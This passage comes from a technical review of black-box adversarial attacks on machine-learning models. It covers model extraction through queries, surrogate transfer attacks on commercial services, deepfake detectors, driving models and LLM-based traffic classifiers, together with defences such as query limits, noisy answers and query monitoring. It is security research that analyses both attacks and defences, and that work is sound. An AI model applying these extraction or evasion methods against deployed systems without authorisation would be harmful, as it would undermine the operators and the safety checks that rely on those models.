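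To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list in one pass. The attacker fills a reservoir with the first $\kappa$ images. When the $i$-th image arrives, it enters with probability $\kappa/i$ and replaces a randomly chosen occupant. At the end, every image on the list has had the same chance of being in the reservoir. Only those $\kappa$ images get shifted copies in that round. If the first $s$ rounds double the set as before, the total is

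$$n\cdot 2^{s} + \kappa\,(r-s).$$

With $n=100$, $s=3$, $\kappa=400$ and $r=6$, the total is $800 + 1{,}200 = 2{,}000$ queries. Ten rounds take 3,600. The last row of the table combines reservoir sampling with the alternating step. With this combination, the attacker could save more than two thirds of the queries with little loss in effectiveness. Google's model even misclassified more of the images from the logistic surrogate than it did when that surrogate was built with 6,400 queries.

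These results were evidence that an ordinary user could fool a secret model on a company's server. They are less alarming as a measure of risk today, because the task was easy and the budget was large. A budget of 0.3 allows a root-mean-square change three times as large as the enlarged perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues. In a test on a local target, the attack's success rose from 22% at a budget of 0.25 to 85% at 0.5. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which is very easy to fool.

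The researchers also tried a somewhat harder task with a target they trained themselves, a network that recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Starting from 500 or 1,000 seeds, their surrogates were 60% to 71% accurate, and the target misclassified 64% to 69% of the adversarial examples.

### Surrogates of a different type

Amazon's documentation listed the type of model it used, but Google did not disclose its own. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) therefore tested how much the surrogate's type matters. They trained five models on the same 50,000 MNIST images: a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. They built adversarial examples on each model and tried them on all five, and on a majority vote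 of the five.

Transfer rates varied widely between pairs of models. Examples built on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. They fooled the majority vote on 44.14% of the images, so combining different types of model gave only partial protection. Rates ranged from 47.20% to 89.29% against the decision tree, the easiest target, and from 0.82% to 38.27% against the neural network, the hardest. The attack on the decision tree changed images by 1.05% on average, compared with 11.5% for the other attacks, so the rates for examples built on the tree are not comparable with the rest.

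The paper concludes that machine learning models are vulnerable to such attacks regardless of their structure, but the matrix does not fully support this for networks. An attacker targeting a network would do better to build examples on another network. When the team trained five networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits, examples built on any of them with a slightly larger budget of 0.3 fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. For logistic regressions, the rate was above 94%.

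Papernot and colleagues also tested how well surrogates trained on query results could imitate each type of target model. The table gives the share of test digits that the surrogate and the target labeled the same way after nine rounds of augmentation.

| Surrogate | Network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, plain method | 78.0% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 62.8% | 81.8% |
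| Network, alternating step | 89.3% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| Network, alternating step and reservoir sampling | 82.9% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 48.6% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression, alternating step | 69.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 34.1% | 71.0% |

Network surrogates imitated every model except the decision tree reasonably well. Support vector machines made poor surrogates. They agreed with another support vector machine on 79.8% of the digits, but with the network and the logistic regression on only 12%, little better than the 10% expected from random guessing.

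### Choosing the most informative queries

Reservoir sampling picks images at random, although some queries reveal more about the target than others. Suppose the target flags any number above a secret threshold between 0 and 1. An attacker who queries random numbers needs roughly 1,000 answers to locate the threshold to within 0.001. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval needs ten, because each answer halves the interval and $2^{-10}$ is just under 0.001. Choosing each query based on earlier answers is called active learning. It was developed to save human annotators' time, but it also works when the labels come from a model under attack.

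Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, used this parallel to build attacks. For linear classifiers with $d$ inputs, a learner that can invent its own queries needs a number of them proportional to $d\log(1/e)$ to find the weights to within an error $e$, while a learner that can't choose its examples needs roughly $d/e$ of them to reach an error rate of $e$. The team extracted a classifier with 64 inputs to within $e = 10^{-4}$, using 900 queries that returned only the winning label. At Amazon's price of \$0.0001 per answer, the queries cost nine cents.

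A transfer attacker could stop much sooner. The error here is the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors, both scaled to length 1, so it gives the cosine between them directly:

$$\|w-\hat w\|^2 = 2-2\cos\theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \cos\theta = 1-\frac{e^2}{2}.$$

At $e = 0.5$ the cosine is 0.875, and the attacker needs only 1.14 times the white-box budget. At $e = 0.1$ the attacker needs half a percent more than the white-box budget, so extracting the weights to four decimal places would barely help.

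For neural networks, the attacker can't halve an interval and has to guess which images would be informative. Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, changed Papernot's procedure in two ways. Instead of a fixed step, they generated candidate images with stronger attacks on the surrogate, which push an image just across the surrogate's decision boundary. They then queried only the best candidates, which they chose by one of two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty:

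$$H(x) = -\sum_k \hat p_k(x)\log \hat p_k(x), \qquad M(x) = \hat p_{(1)}(x) - \hat p_{(2)}(x).$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the probabilities are spread over many labels. The margin $M$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and a small margin means the image is close to a decision boundary. The two measures can rank images differently. For example, an image with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) over three labels has margin 0 and entropy 0.69, while one with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has margin 0.2 and entropy 1.03. Choosing the query with the smallest margin would select the first image, while choosing the one with the highest entropy would select the second.

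Both rules can fill the training set with near-duplicates from one stretch of the boundary. Li and colleagues therefore also ranked each candidate by its distance from the nearest image already in the set,

$$D(x) = \min_{x'\in S}\|x-x'\|,$$

and added this rank to the rank for uncertainty. Every method started from 100 seeds, and the researchers included random selection from the same candidates as a control.

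On MNIST, the original method needed more than 10,000 queries to reduce the target's accuracy under attack to 10%. The entropy rule needed over 1,600, and entropy combined with distance needed 600. Random selection ended up performing about as well as the original method, so the improvement came from the choice of images, not from the smaller batches.

Li and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10 is harder to believe. They report that attacks built on a surrogate trained with 400 well-chosen queries reduced the target's accuracy to 10%. When they queried every image they generated, using 25,600 queries, the attacks reduced it only to 34%. It is hard to see how 300 chosen images, on top of the seeds, could improve the surrogate so much more than 25,500 unchosen ones. Their MNIST result is a more reliable guide to how many queries an attacker can save by choosing images carefully.

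### A good copy and a good surrogate

Three measurements can describe a surrogate. Its accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it labels correctly. Its agreement is the share that it labels the same way as the target, including the target's mistakes. A surrogate that made no mistakes would agree with Amazon's model on only 92% of inputs, because that model mislabels the other 8%. A surrogate's transfer rate is the success rate of attacks built on it. Only the transfer rate measures the attack, but it is the most awkward for an attacker to check because it requires sending adversarial examples to the target.

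In the digit experiments by Papernot and colleagues, attacks tended to transfer better from more accurate surrogates. They trained nine surrogate architectures against one target, with accuracy ranging from 69.0% to 82.8% and transfer from 43.5% to 75.7%. The correlation between the two, calculated from their reported figures, is about 0.88. They nonetheless say there is no strong correlation between accuracy and transfer, and on traffic signs their least accurate surrogate did transfer at least as well as the other two. The digit surrogates are easier to compare, because all nine learned from the same seeds by the same procedure, while two of the traffic-sign surrogates had twice as many seeds as the third.

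The best of the nine surrogates had exactly the same architecture as the target. At a budget of 0.4, the other eight transferred at rates from 43.5% to 66.0%. The paper describes the effect of architecture as limited, and the rates did converge at larger budgets, where the eight reached 72% to 80%. But at 0.4, an attacker who did not know the architecture would have had a transfer rate about 10 to 32 points lower.

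A surrogate's agreement with the target can also be a misleading guide to how well attacks transfer. The next table compares some of Li and colleagues' surrogates, trained on equal numbers of queries without active selection. The rows differ in how the attacker generated the images to query. Every attack on the target used the fast gradient sign method, so lower accuracy in the last column means better transfer.

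| Task and queries | Method for generating queries | Agreement with target | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 12,800 | One gradient-sign step | 86.8% | 9.1% |
| MNIST, 12,800 | Large changes to a few pixels (JSMA) | 92.6% | 13.0% |
| MNIST, 12,800 | Optimised small change (C&W) | 93.1% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 25,600 | One gradient-sign step | 84.1% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 25,600 | Shortest path to the boundary (DeepFool) | 79.7% | 25.8% |
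| CIFAR-10, 25,600 | Optimised small change (C&W) | 72.6% | 33.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate that agreed most with the target produced the weakest attack of the three. Agreement depends on the labels the models give to ordinary photographs, whereas a transfer attack depends on the direction in which the scores change as a photograph is altered. Defenders therefore can't assume that an inaccurate extracted copy is harmless.

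### When ordinary data is enough

Inventing queries is worthwhile only if the attacker has no better inputs to send. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compared published extraction attacks with a very simple baseline, in which the attacker has a random part of the target's training data, asks the target to label it and trains a copy on the answers. The table gives the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

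| Data the attacker holds | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the training set | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% of the training set | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| The target itself | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Extra queries from other sources raised the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when attackers had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but by at most 1.4% when they had half of it. Truly random images worked far worse as queries than photographs from another collection. DFME did well with artificial images alone, but it used 20 million queries. It trained a generator to find inputs on which the copy and target disagree.

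Shafran and colleagues also compared copies trained on all the target's probabilities, on only its top label, and on the dataset's true labels, which require no queries to the target. The copies were about equally good, and full probabilities did not make them learn faster. Full probabilities helped somewhat when the attacker had little relevant data and sent very different inputs instead.

So an attacker with a good supply of realistic inputs can query the target with a random selection of them, and one who also has the labels may not need to query at all. True labels were also good enough for the surrogates Biggio and colleagues trained in 2013. But Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy, and the previous table shows why accuracy alone doesn't establish how well attacks transfer. A surrogate trained on the target's answers might still reproduce some of its particular errors. Their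 baseline also assumes the attacker has a tenth of the company's training data, which few outsiders could obtain.

### A surrogate for a single image

The surrogates so far have to imitate the target over the whole task. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, build one for the neighbourhood of a single image $x$, and they prove that under certain assumptions it will produce an adversarial example. The attacker draws 10,000 images from a separate collection, keeps the 299 closest to $x$ and has the target label them. These and $x$ itself form the surrogate's first training set. Each round then goes as follows. The attacker trains the surrogate and uses the momentum attack to find a point $z_j$ near $x$ that fools it. If $z_j$ also fools the target, the attack is over. Otherwise the attacker adds $z_j$ to the training set with the target's label, and limits the next search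 to points within

$$\rho_j = c\,\|z_j - z_{j-1}\|_\infty$$

of $z_j$, where $c$ is slightly less than 1 and $z_0 = x$. The search region always stays inside the original one, which has radius $\delta$ around $x$.

The proof rests on the fact that successive points have to get closer together. Their distance in round $n$ is at most $c^{\,n-1}\delta$. Assume that the surrogate always learns its training labels with some confidence, so that half the gap between its top score and the next is more than $m$. Assume also that its scores change by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance. Two points closer than $m/\gamma$ must then get the same label if one of them is in the training set. This happens once

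$$n-1 \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/m)}{\ln(1/c)} .$$

At that stage the surrogate gives $z_n$ the same label as $z_{n-1}$. This label is wrong, because $z_n$ fools the surrogate. It is also the label the target gave $z_{n-1}$, because the surrogate learned it from the target. The target must therefore have already misclassified $z_{n-1}$, so the attack has succeeded.

The argument's most important additional assumption is that, in every round, the attacker can find a point $z_j$ that fools the surrogate inside a region that keeps shrinking. If the target labels everything within $\delta$ of $x$ correctly, the surrogate will keep learning correct labels, and at some point no such $z_j$ will exist. A randomised-smoothing certificate that covers the region rules out success from the start. The theorem therefore shows that the attacker can't keep fooling the surrogate forever without also fooling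 the target, but not that every black-box model has an adversarial example within reach.

The guarantee also had little chance to take effect in the experiments. On ImageNet the attacker had 500 queries and used 300 of them to build the first training set, leaving 200. The radius was $\delta = 0.125$ and the shrinking factor was $c = 0.99$. If a change of 4/255 changes the surrogate's prediction on one of its training images, $\gamma/m$ must be at least 64, and the formula then requires more than 200 rounds. The attack's results are therefore better treated as ordinary measurements.

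Against a ResNet-50 that returned only labels, the attack succeeded on all 100 test images with an average of 488 queries each. The average change was 0.153 in the max norm, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA, the next-best attack, which searches for the target's decision boundary directly. But 0.153 is about 39/255, which is more than twice the usual limit and also exceeds the attack's intended radius of 0.125. Wang and colleagues' best query-free attack was effective at 16/255, but it relied on a public pretrained surrogate, so the new method is of more interest where no such surrogate exists. The new method also needs new queries for every image, whereas Papernot's surrogate could attack any number of images once trained.

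### Inferring the hyperparameters and the architecture

An attacker can sometimes work out the settings that a defender has hidden. Ridge regression, a simple method for predicting numbers, shows how. Training chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|Xw-y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs, $y$ holds the correct answers and $\lambda$, in this formula, is the regularisation strength. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $X^{\top}(Xw-y)+\lambda w = 0$. Anyone who knows $X$, $y$ and $w$ can solve this for the secret setting:

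$$\lambda = \frac{w^{\top}X^{\top}(y-Xw)}{\|w\|^2}.$$

If two training examples have inputs 1 and 2 and answers 1 and 2, and the finished weight is 0.5, the formula gives $\lambda = 0.5 \times 2.5 / 0.25 = 5$. Wang and Gong (2018) used this condition to attack several kinds of model. The attacker must have the training data, know the algorithm, and either have the weights or extract them first. The method is therefore better suited to a customer who wants to copy a provider's expensively tuned settings than to an outsider planning a transfer attack. Someone with the weights could compute the target's gradients directly and would not need $\lambda$.

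Architecture is more useful to a transfer attacker, who can guess it from less information. Oh and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of digit classifiers with known designs, then trained another model to predict a network's design from its outputs on a set of queries. This method needs only query access to the target, but the attacker has to train many networks for the same kind of task.

An attacker can also train several surrogates and see which works best, as Papernot and colleagues suggest. At Amazon, whose model was a logistic regression, the logistic surrogate beat the network by nearly nine points after 800 queries. At Google, the logistic surrogate won after 800 queries but the network won after 6,400, so the comparison gave no clear answer, although the attack still succeeded.

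### Limiting, degrading and monitoring queries

The simplest defense is to charge for queries or cap them. At Amazon's old price, the 2,000 queries in Papernot's refined attack would cost 20 cents and the 6,400 in the plain version 64 cents, so the price is no obstacle. DFME's 20 million would cost \$2,000. A cap of 100 queries per user per day would stretch the refined attack to 20 days. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker can split the queries among several accounts, though they did not test this against a working detector.

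Returning only labels removes the easiest attacks. If a linear model with 64 inputs returns its raw score, an attacker can read off the weights in 64 queries by setting each input to 1 in turn and the rest to 0. With labels alone, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries, which is still trivial to carry out. Every surrogate in Papernot's two studies learned from labels alone. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them.

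A service could give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose it flips each yes-or-no answer with a fixed probability $\rho$ below one half, drawn afresh every time. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority. If extraction without noise needs $q$ queries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\beta}$$

queries are enough with noise, where $\beta$ is a small allowance for failure. A purpose-built algorithm did better than this. With 40% of the answers wrong, it extracted the 64-input classifier in 36,546 queries, for \$3.65. Honest users would have abandoned the service long before. Noise that varies with the input held up better against active learners, but a passive learner, which does not choose its queries according to earlier answers, still extracted the model.

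Another option is to give false answers only to suspicious queries. To test how much attackers learn from unfamiliar inputs, Shafran and colleagues built a model that gave its real answer when its confidence was high and a consistent false one when it was low. The attackers' copies became much less accurate, often no better than if the attacker had sent no extra queries. The effect was weaker on some of the text queries, which resembled real inputs. But honest users sometimes send inputs on which the model's confidence is low, and they would get false answers too.

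A defender that stores recent queries can also search for related ones. In Papernot's procedure, each new image differs from an earlier one by exactly 0.1 in almost every pixel, apart from clipping, so such pairs would be easy to spot. An attacker could hide the pattern from any check limited to a single account by splitting the originals and their shifted copies between accounts. An attacker with enough natural images could avoid the pattern altogether by sending a random selection of real photographs, which looks like normal use. Shafran and colleagues argue that no defence can stop this attacker without spoiling the answers ordinary users receive.

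Retraining the target did not protect it from a second attack in the one case that Papernot and colleagues tried. They added adversarial examples to the training data for Google's service, had it train a new model, and built a new surrogate from fresh queries. Google's new model misclassified 94.2% of the surrogate's adversarial examples after three rounds and all of them after six.

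## Experiments on withholding knowledge from the attacker

A defender who hides a model usually hides several things at once, so when an attack fails it is hard to tell which secret stopped it. Comparing attackers who differ in only one piece of knowledge shows how much that piece matters. Recent experiments have made this comparison for weights, training settings, model type, training data and the presence of a defence, though some did so more cleanly than others.

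### Weights and training settings

An attacker may know which driving model a self-driving car uses but not its current weights, because a software update may have changed them. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack for this situation. The attacker's vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. The screen shows one of five patterns, each computed to make the victim steer at a certain angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's response, and a program switches patterns to keep the victim on the attacker's route. The patterns are plainly visible, so the attack is not restricted to small perturbations.

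The team computed the patterns on one version of TCP, a public driving model, and used them to attack another version in a simulator. Both versions process images with a ResNet-34, but their later layers differ. The second version followed all four of the attacker's routes to the end. The team then fine-tuned that version on more driving data and attacked it again. The fine-tuned model followed two routes to the end and covered 89% and 79% of the other two, although the paper's text gives 100% for all four. On average, it steered in the intended direction after 73% of the pattern switches, down from 87% before fine-tuning.

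So new weights weakened the attack slightly but did not stop it. Four routes are too few for a precise estimate, and the attacking program can also use the camera to detect when a pattern turns the victim too little and then show a stronger one, which is close to having query access. Gupta and colleagues provide a cleaner test of hidden weights with ten image classifiers trained from different random seeds. In that test, the input perturbations transferred with almost no loss of effect.

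The choice of training hyperparameters matters more than keeping them secret. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the target model's learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. They argue that a low learning rate produces a rougher loss surface, whose gradients align less with those of a typical, smoother surrogate.

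Their mathematical argument for this is incomplete. A rougher target raises the upper limit they derive for transfer unless the gradients also become sufficiently less aligned. The experiments are better evidence. The protection comes from training the model with a low learning rate, so it would remain if the developer published the rate. But publishing it would let an attacker train a surrogate at the same rate, so secrecy might add further protection.

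### The type of model

Network intrusion detectors summarise each connection as a list of numbers, such as its duration and the bytes sent, and classify it as normal or as some kind of attack. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) studied an attacker who knows these numbers but not the kind of model that classifies them, and who never queries that model. The surrogate was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The targets were LightGBM (also tree-based), a small neural network, and seven large language models that received each connection as a line of text.

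Li let the attacker change only the numbers that a sender controls, with limits from 1% to 50% of their usual range. The table averages the results over these limits. The success rate is the share of correctly classified connections that the target misclassified after the attacker changed them.

| Dataset | Language models (average) | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
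| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The attack fooled the language models far more often than the neural network, even though the surrogate agreed with the language models on at most 68% of unaltered connections and with the network on at least 72%. Similarity to the surrogate therefore did not alone determine how easily a model was fooled. If it had, LightGBM would have been the easiest target and the language models the hardest.

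Much of the explanation is probably that the language models are fragile. Li compared the attack with random changes of the same size on one of them, LLaMA3-8B, using RT-IoT2022. The attack succeeded on 60.7% of the connections and the random changes on 45.2%, so about three quarters of the success needed no surrogate. When Li presented the same connections as JSON instead, random changes did at least as well as the attack. Fragility may also explain why three very different surrogates (XGBoost, a neural network and a logistic regression) had nearly identical average success against language models, at 50.1%, 49.6% and 50.5%. Li reasonably takes the similar rates as a sign that the result does not depend on XGBoost, but they could also arise because almost any change can upset the language models.

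Li attributes the near-zero rates against the neural network to the mismatch between the models and does not treat them as evidence that the network is robust. Secrecy would have stopped an attacker who wrongly guessed that the hidden model used trees. But Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments suggest that an attacker who suspects a neural network would do better to train one as the surrogate, and Li's results don't include that attack.

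Knowing the type of model may also change which attack is best. One of Li's methods alters one number at a time, choosing whichever hurts the surrogate most. It usually transferred poorly. But on CIC-IDS-2018, where XGBoost and LightGBM gave the same answer 98% of the time, it fooled LightGBM on 63.1% of the connections, compared with 47.8% for the gradient-based attack in the table. An attacker whose surrogate is nearly identical to the target can exploit details that would be useless against a less similar model.

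All of these rates are for lists of numbers, and Li did not check whether the altered traffic would still work as an attack. Some changes produced fractional packet counts, and rounding the counts on NSL-KDD reduced the success rate by 3.6% at a budget of 5%, and by 22% to 26% at budgets of 15% or more.

### Backbone, pretraining and training data

The most thorough attempt to price these secrets separately is *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*. A deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of three choices:

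- six backbones, the networks that do most of the image processing, of which three were convolutional networks and three were transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet photographs or on face recognition;
- five sets of manipulated images, of which four contained one kind of manipulation (such as swapped faces or edited faces) and the fifth contained them all.

They attacked 2,000 manipulated images with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Each of the 60 detectors served in turn as the surrogate, with the other 59 as targets, so each attack gave $60 \times 59 = 3{,}540$ ordered surrogate-target pairs. An attack succeeded if a target that had recognised the image as fake now accepted it as authentic, so the target's ordinary mistakes did not count.

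One attack was an adapted version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, searches for a perturbation that survives small changes to the picture. Let $m_s(x)$ be the surrogate's score measured from its threshold, so that a negative value means "authentic". The attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\max\big\{m_s\big(T(x+\delta)\big)+\kappa,\;0\big\}\Big],$$

where $T$ is a slight random rotation, shift and rescaling with a little noise. With $\kappa=1$, the attack keeps pushing until the surrogate's score is a full unit past the threshold.

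Both attacks fooled their own surrogates more than 99% of the time. Averaged over all other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.21% of the images and CW-EOT on 19.52%. The extra margin and the random transformations may both have helped CW-EOT, since enlarging perturbations and transforming inputs improved transfer in earlier experiments.

To isolate the effect of the backbone, the researchers held everything else fixed. For example, one group paired surrogates pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on swapped faces with targets pretrained on face recognition and then trained on edited faces. Of the 36 pairs in this group, six had the same backbone on both sides and 30 had different ones. The researchers subtracted the average success rate of the 30 from that of the six, then averaged this difference over 90 such groups. They treated the other characteristics the same way. The table gives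 the gain from sharing each characteristic in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Kind of manipulated training images | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Convolutional or transformer design, with different backbones | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

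Every match helped the attacker, but the most helpful one depended on the attack. The researchers suggest that a shared backbone makes two detectors sensitive to similar small changes, while shared data leads different designs to learn the same fragile cues. They did not measure gradients or internal representations, so their explanation is a hypothesis.

These gains are not quite the value of a secret, because an attacker without the information can still guess correctly:

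$$\text{cost of the secret to the attacker} \;\approx\; \text{gain from a match} \times \text{chance of guessing wrong}.$$

An attacker who picks one of the six backbones at random is wrong five times in six. If the backbone is hidden, the attacker would therefore lose about 18.6 points with AutoAttack and 11.2 with CW-EOT. For pretraining, a random guess between two options is wrong half the time, so the attacker loses 4.7 points with AutoAttack and 10.6 with CW-EOT. Real attackers can do better than random guessing, because many developers start from the same few public checkpoints.

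The experiment may understate the value of private training data, because all the detectors learned from the same authentic images and only the manipulated ones differed. The researchers also trained each combination just once, so they could not measure the effect of hiding the weights alone or how much the results vary between training runs.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reports far higher rates in another recent test of deepfake detectors, which used five detectors and a budget of 9/255. The iterated gradient attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the surrogate was the target itself, and 89.8% of the time when it was a different detector. All five detectors were trained on the same dataset, which probably helped the attack, and the rates include pictures that the target would have misclassified anyway. In a "cross-dataset" test with different detectors,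 the rate was 66.7%. That test changed the pictures under attack but not the surrogates' training data, so it can't show what an attacker loses when the training data is secret.

### One surrogate or the best of sixty

The average of 19.52% describes an attacker who picks one surrogate without knowing which suits the target. The deepfake researchers also calculated what the whole collection of surrogates could achieve. For each image they asked whether any of the perturbations fooled the target:

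$$\text{success on } x_i \;=\; \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{s\in S,\;a\in A}\, m_t\big(x_i^{(s,a)}\big) < 0\Big].$$

Here $x_i^{(s,a)}$ is image $i$ after attack $a$ on surrogate $s$, and $m_t$ is the target's score. With every other detector allowed as a surrogate, the average success rate over the 60 targets was 96.37%. Excluding every surrogate that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated images lowered the rate to 64.48%.

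This last figure is an upper bound on what these perturbations could do, because it counts a success if any one of them works, and an attacker with a single attempt can't tell which one that is. For a target trained on one kind of manipulation, the rule leaves 30 surrogates (five backbones, two kinds of pretraining and three other training sets), and using two attacks gives 60 versions of each picture. If each version had only a 3% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would work 84% of the time.

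The bound is realistic for an attacker who can submit all 60 versions and see which pass, or who needs only one copy to get through a filter. The researchers likewise call the figures upper bounds that exceed what an attacker without feedback could expect, and they conclude that keeping the model and its data secret is not enough against attackers who can probe the target.

Hiding the backbone and training data lowered the bound from 96.37% to 64.48%, although part of the drop comes from having fewer versions to try. AutoAttack alone fell from 91.90% to 29.71%, much more than CW-EOT, which fell from 90.01% to 62.59%. An attacker without feedback could also build a single perturbation on many surrogates together, as in the ensemble attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The deepfake experiment did not include this option, although it would be the natural choice for an attacker with one attempt and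 many models.

### Whether the model has a defence

A defender can also hide whether the model is defended against adversarial examples. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much this information helps an attacker. They used nine attacks and 181 models, with 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

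Their main measure, "accuracy degradation", is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. Like Wang and colleagues' success rate, it includes mistakes the target makes without an attack. On ImageNet, for example, attacks built on ordinary surrogates produced an average accuracy degradation of 30.04% for defended targets. But those targets already misclassified 28.34% of the unaltered images, so the attacks added only 1.70 percentage points. The next table gives the added errors, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks.

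| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ordinary targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, ordinary targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.72 | 7.15 | 5.36 | 3.41 |
| Defended, median | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.23 | 8.27 | 7.75 | 4.38 |

As in Djilani and colleagues' tests, attackers do better when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both ordinary. The difference is largest for the strongest attacks. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum and variance tuning, added 3.40 points with an ordinary surrogate and 17.19 with the median defended one. But two weak attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better on defended ImageNet targets with ordinary surrogates. LGV also worked well on ordinary targets even with defended surrogates,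 perhaps because its extra training of the surrogate undoes the defence.

Fenaux and colleagues also report that the surrogate's robustness hardly affects the attack's success, which seems to conflict with the benefit of matching. They attacked defended CIFAR-10 targets using ten defended surrogates, chosen to range from the least to the most robust. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

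The two findings concern different changes to the surrogate. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with even the least robust defended one added 4.61 points against defended CIFAR-10 targets, while going from the least to the most robust defended surrogate added only another 1.12. All ten surrogates in the correlation test were already defended, so the test covered only the second change. This fits the shared-features account if even weak defensive training gives a surrogate enough in common with a defended target. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the test shows only that making a defended surrogate more robust has no large and consistent effect.

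### The disclosure game

Fenaux and colleagues set up a game to find out what a defender gains by withholding information from the attacker. The defender deploys either an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker builds the attack on either an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The attacker tries to maximize the target's errors, while the defender tries to minimize them. The target's total error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet were as follows.

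| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Attack from an ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attack from a defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces which model it will use, the attacker uses the matching surrogate. The error rate is then 58.16% with an ordinary model and 36.41% with a defended one, so the defender chooses the defended model.

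If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes deploying an ordinary model. Let $q$ be the probability of doing so. The best $q$ makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker, because otherwise the attacker would simply use the better one:

$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) \;=\; 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q).$$

Collecting terms gives $29.72\,q = 6.40$, so $q = 0.2153$. The defender should leave the model undefended 21.53% of the time. The expected error rate is then

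$$30.01 + 28.15 \times 0.2153 \approx 36.07,$$

which is 0.34 points below the 36.41% that follows an announcement. The same reasoning from the other side has the attacker use an ordinary surrogate 5.28% of the time.

The attacker gains the 0.34 points by learning which model the defender deployed. Learning the policy wouldn't help, because an attacker who knows that $q$ is 21.53% still can't get more than 36.07%. This agrees with Meunier and colleagues' result for random mixtures.

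Fenaux and colleagues solved the game for all nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure made no difference in 7 of the 18 cases. In the other 11, it left the defender between 0.02 and 1.04 points worse off, with the largest loss against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

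Even these small effects are due in large part to errors that the models make without any attack. In the VNI-FGSM game, the only reason to deploy an ordinary model is that it makes fewer errors than the defended model when the attacker uses a defended surrogate, 34.84% against 36.41%. The attack raises the ordinary model's error rate more, by 10.62 points compared with 8.07, but the ordinary model's error rate without an attack is 4.12 points lower. If the game counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model would do better against both surrogates, and the defender would have no reason to mix models or hide anything.

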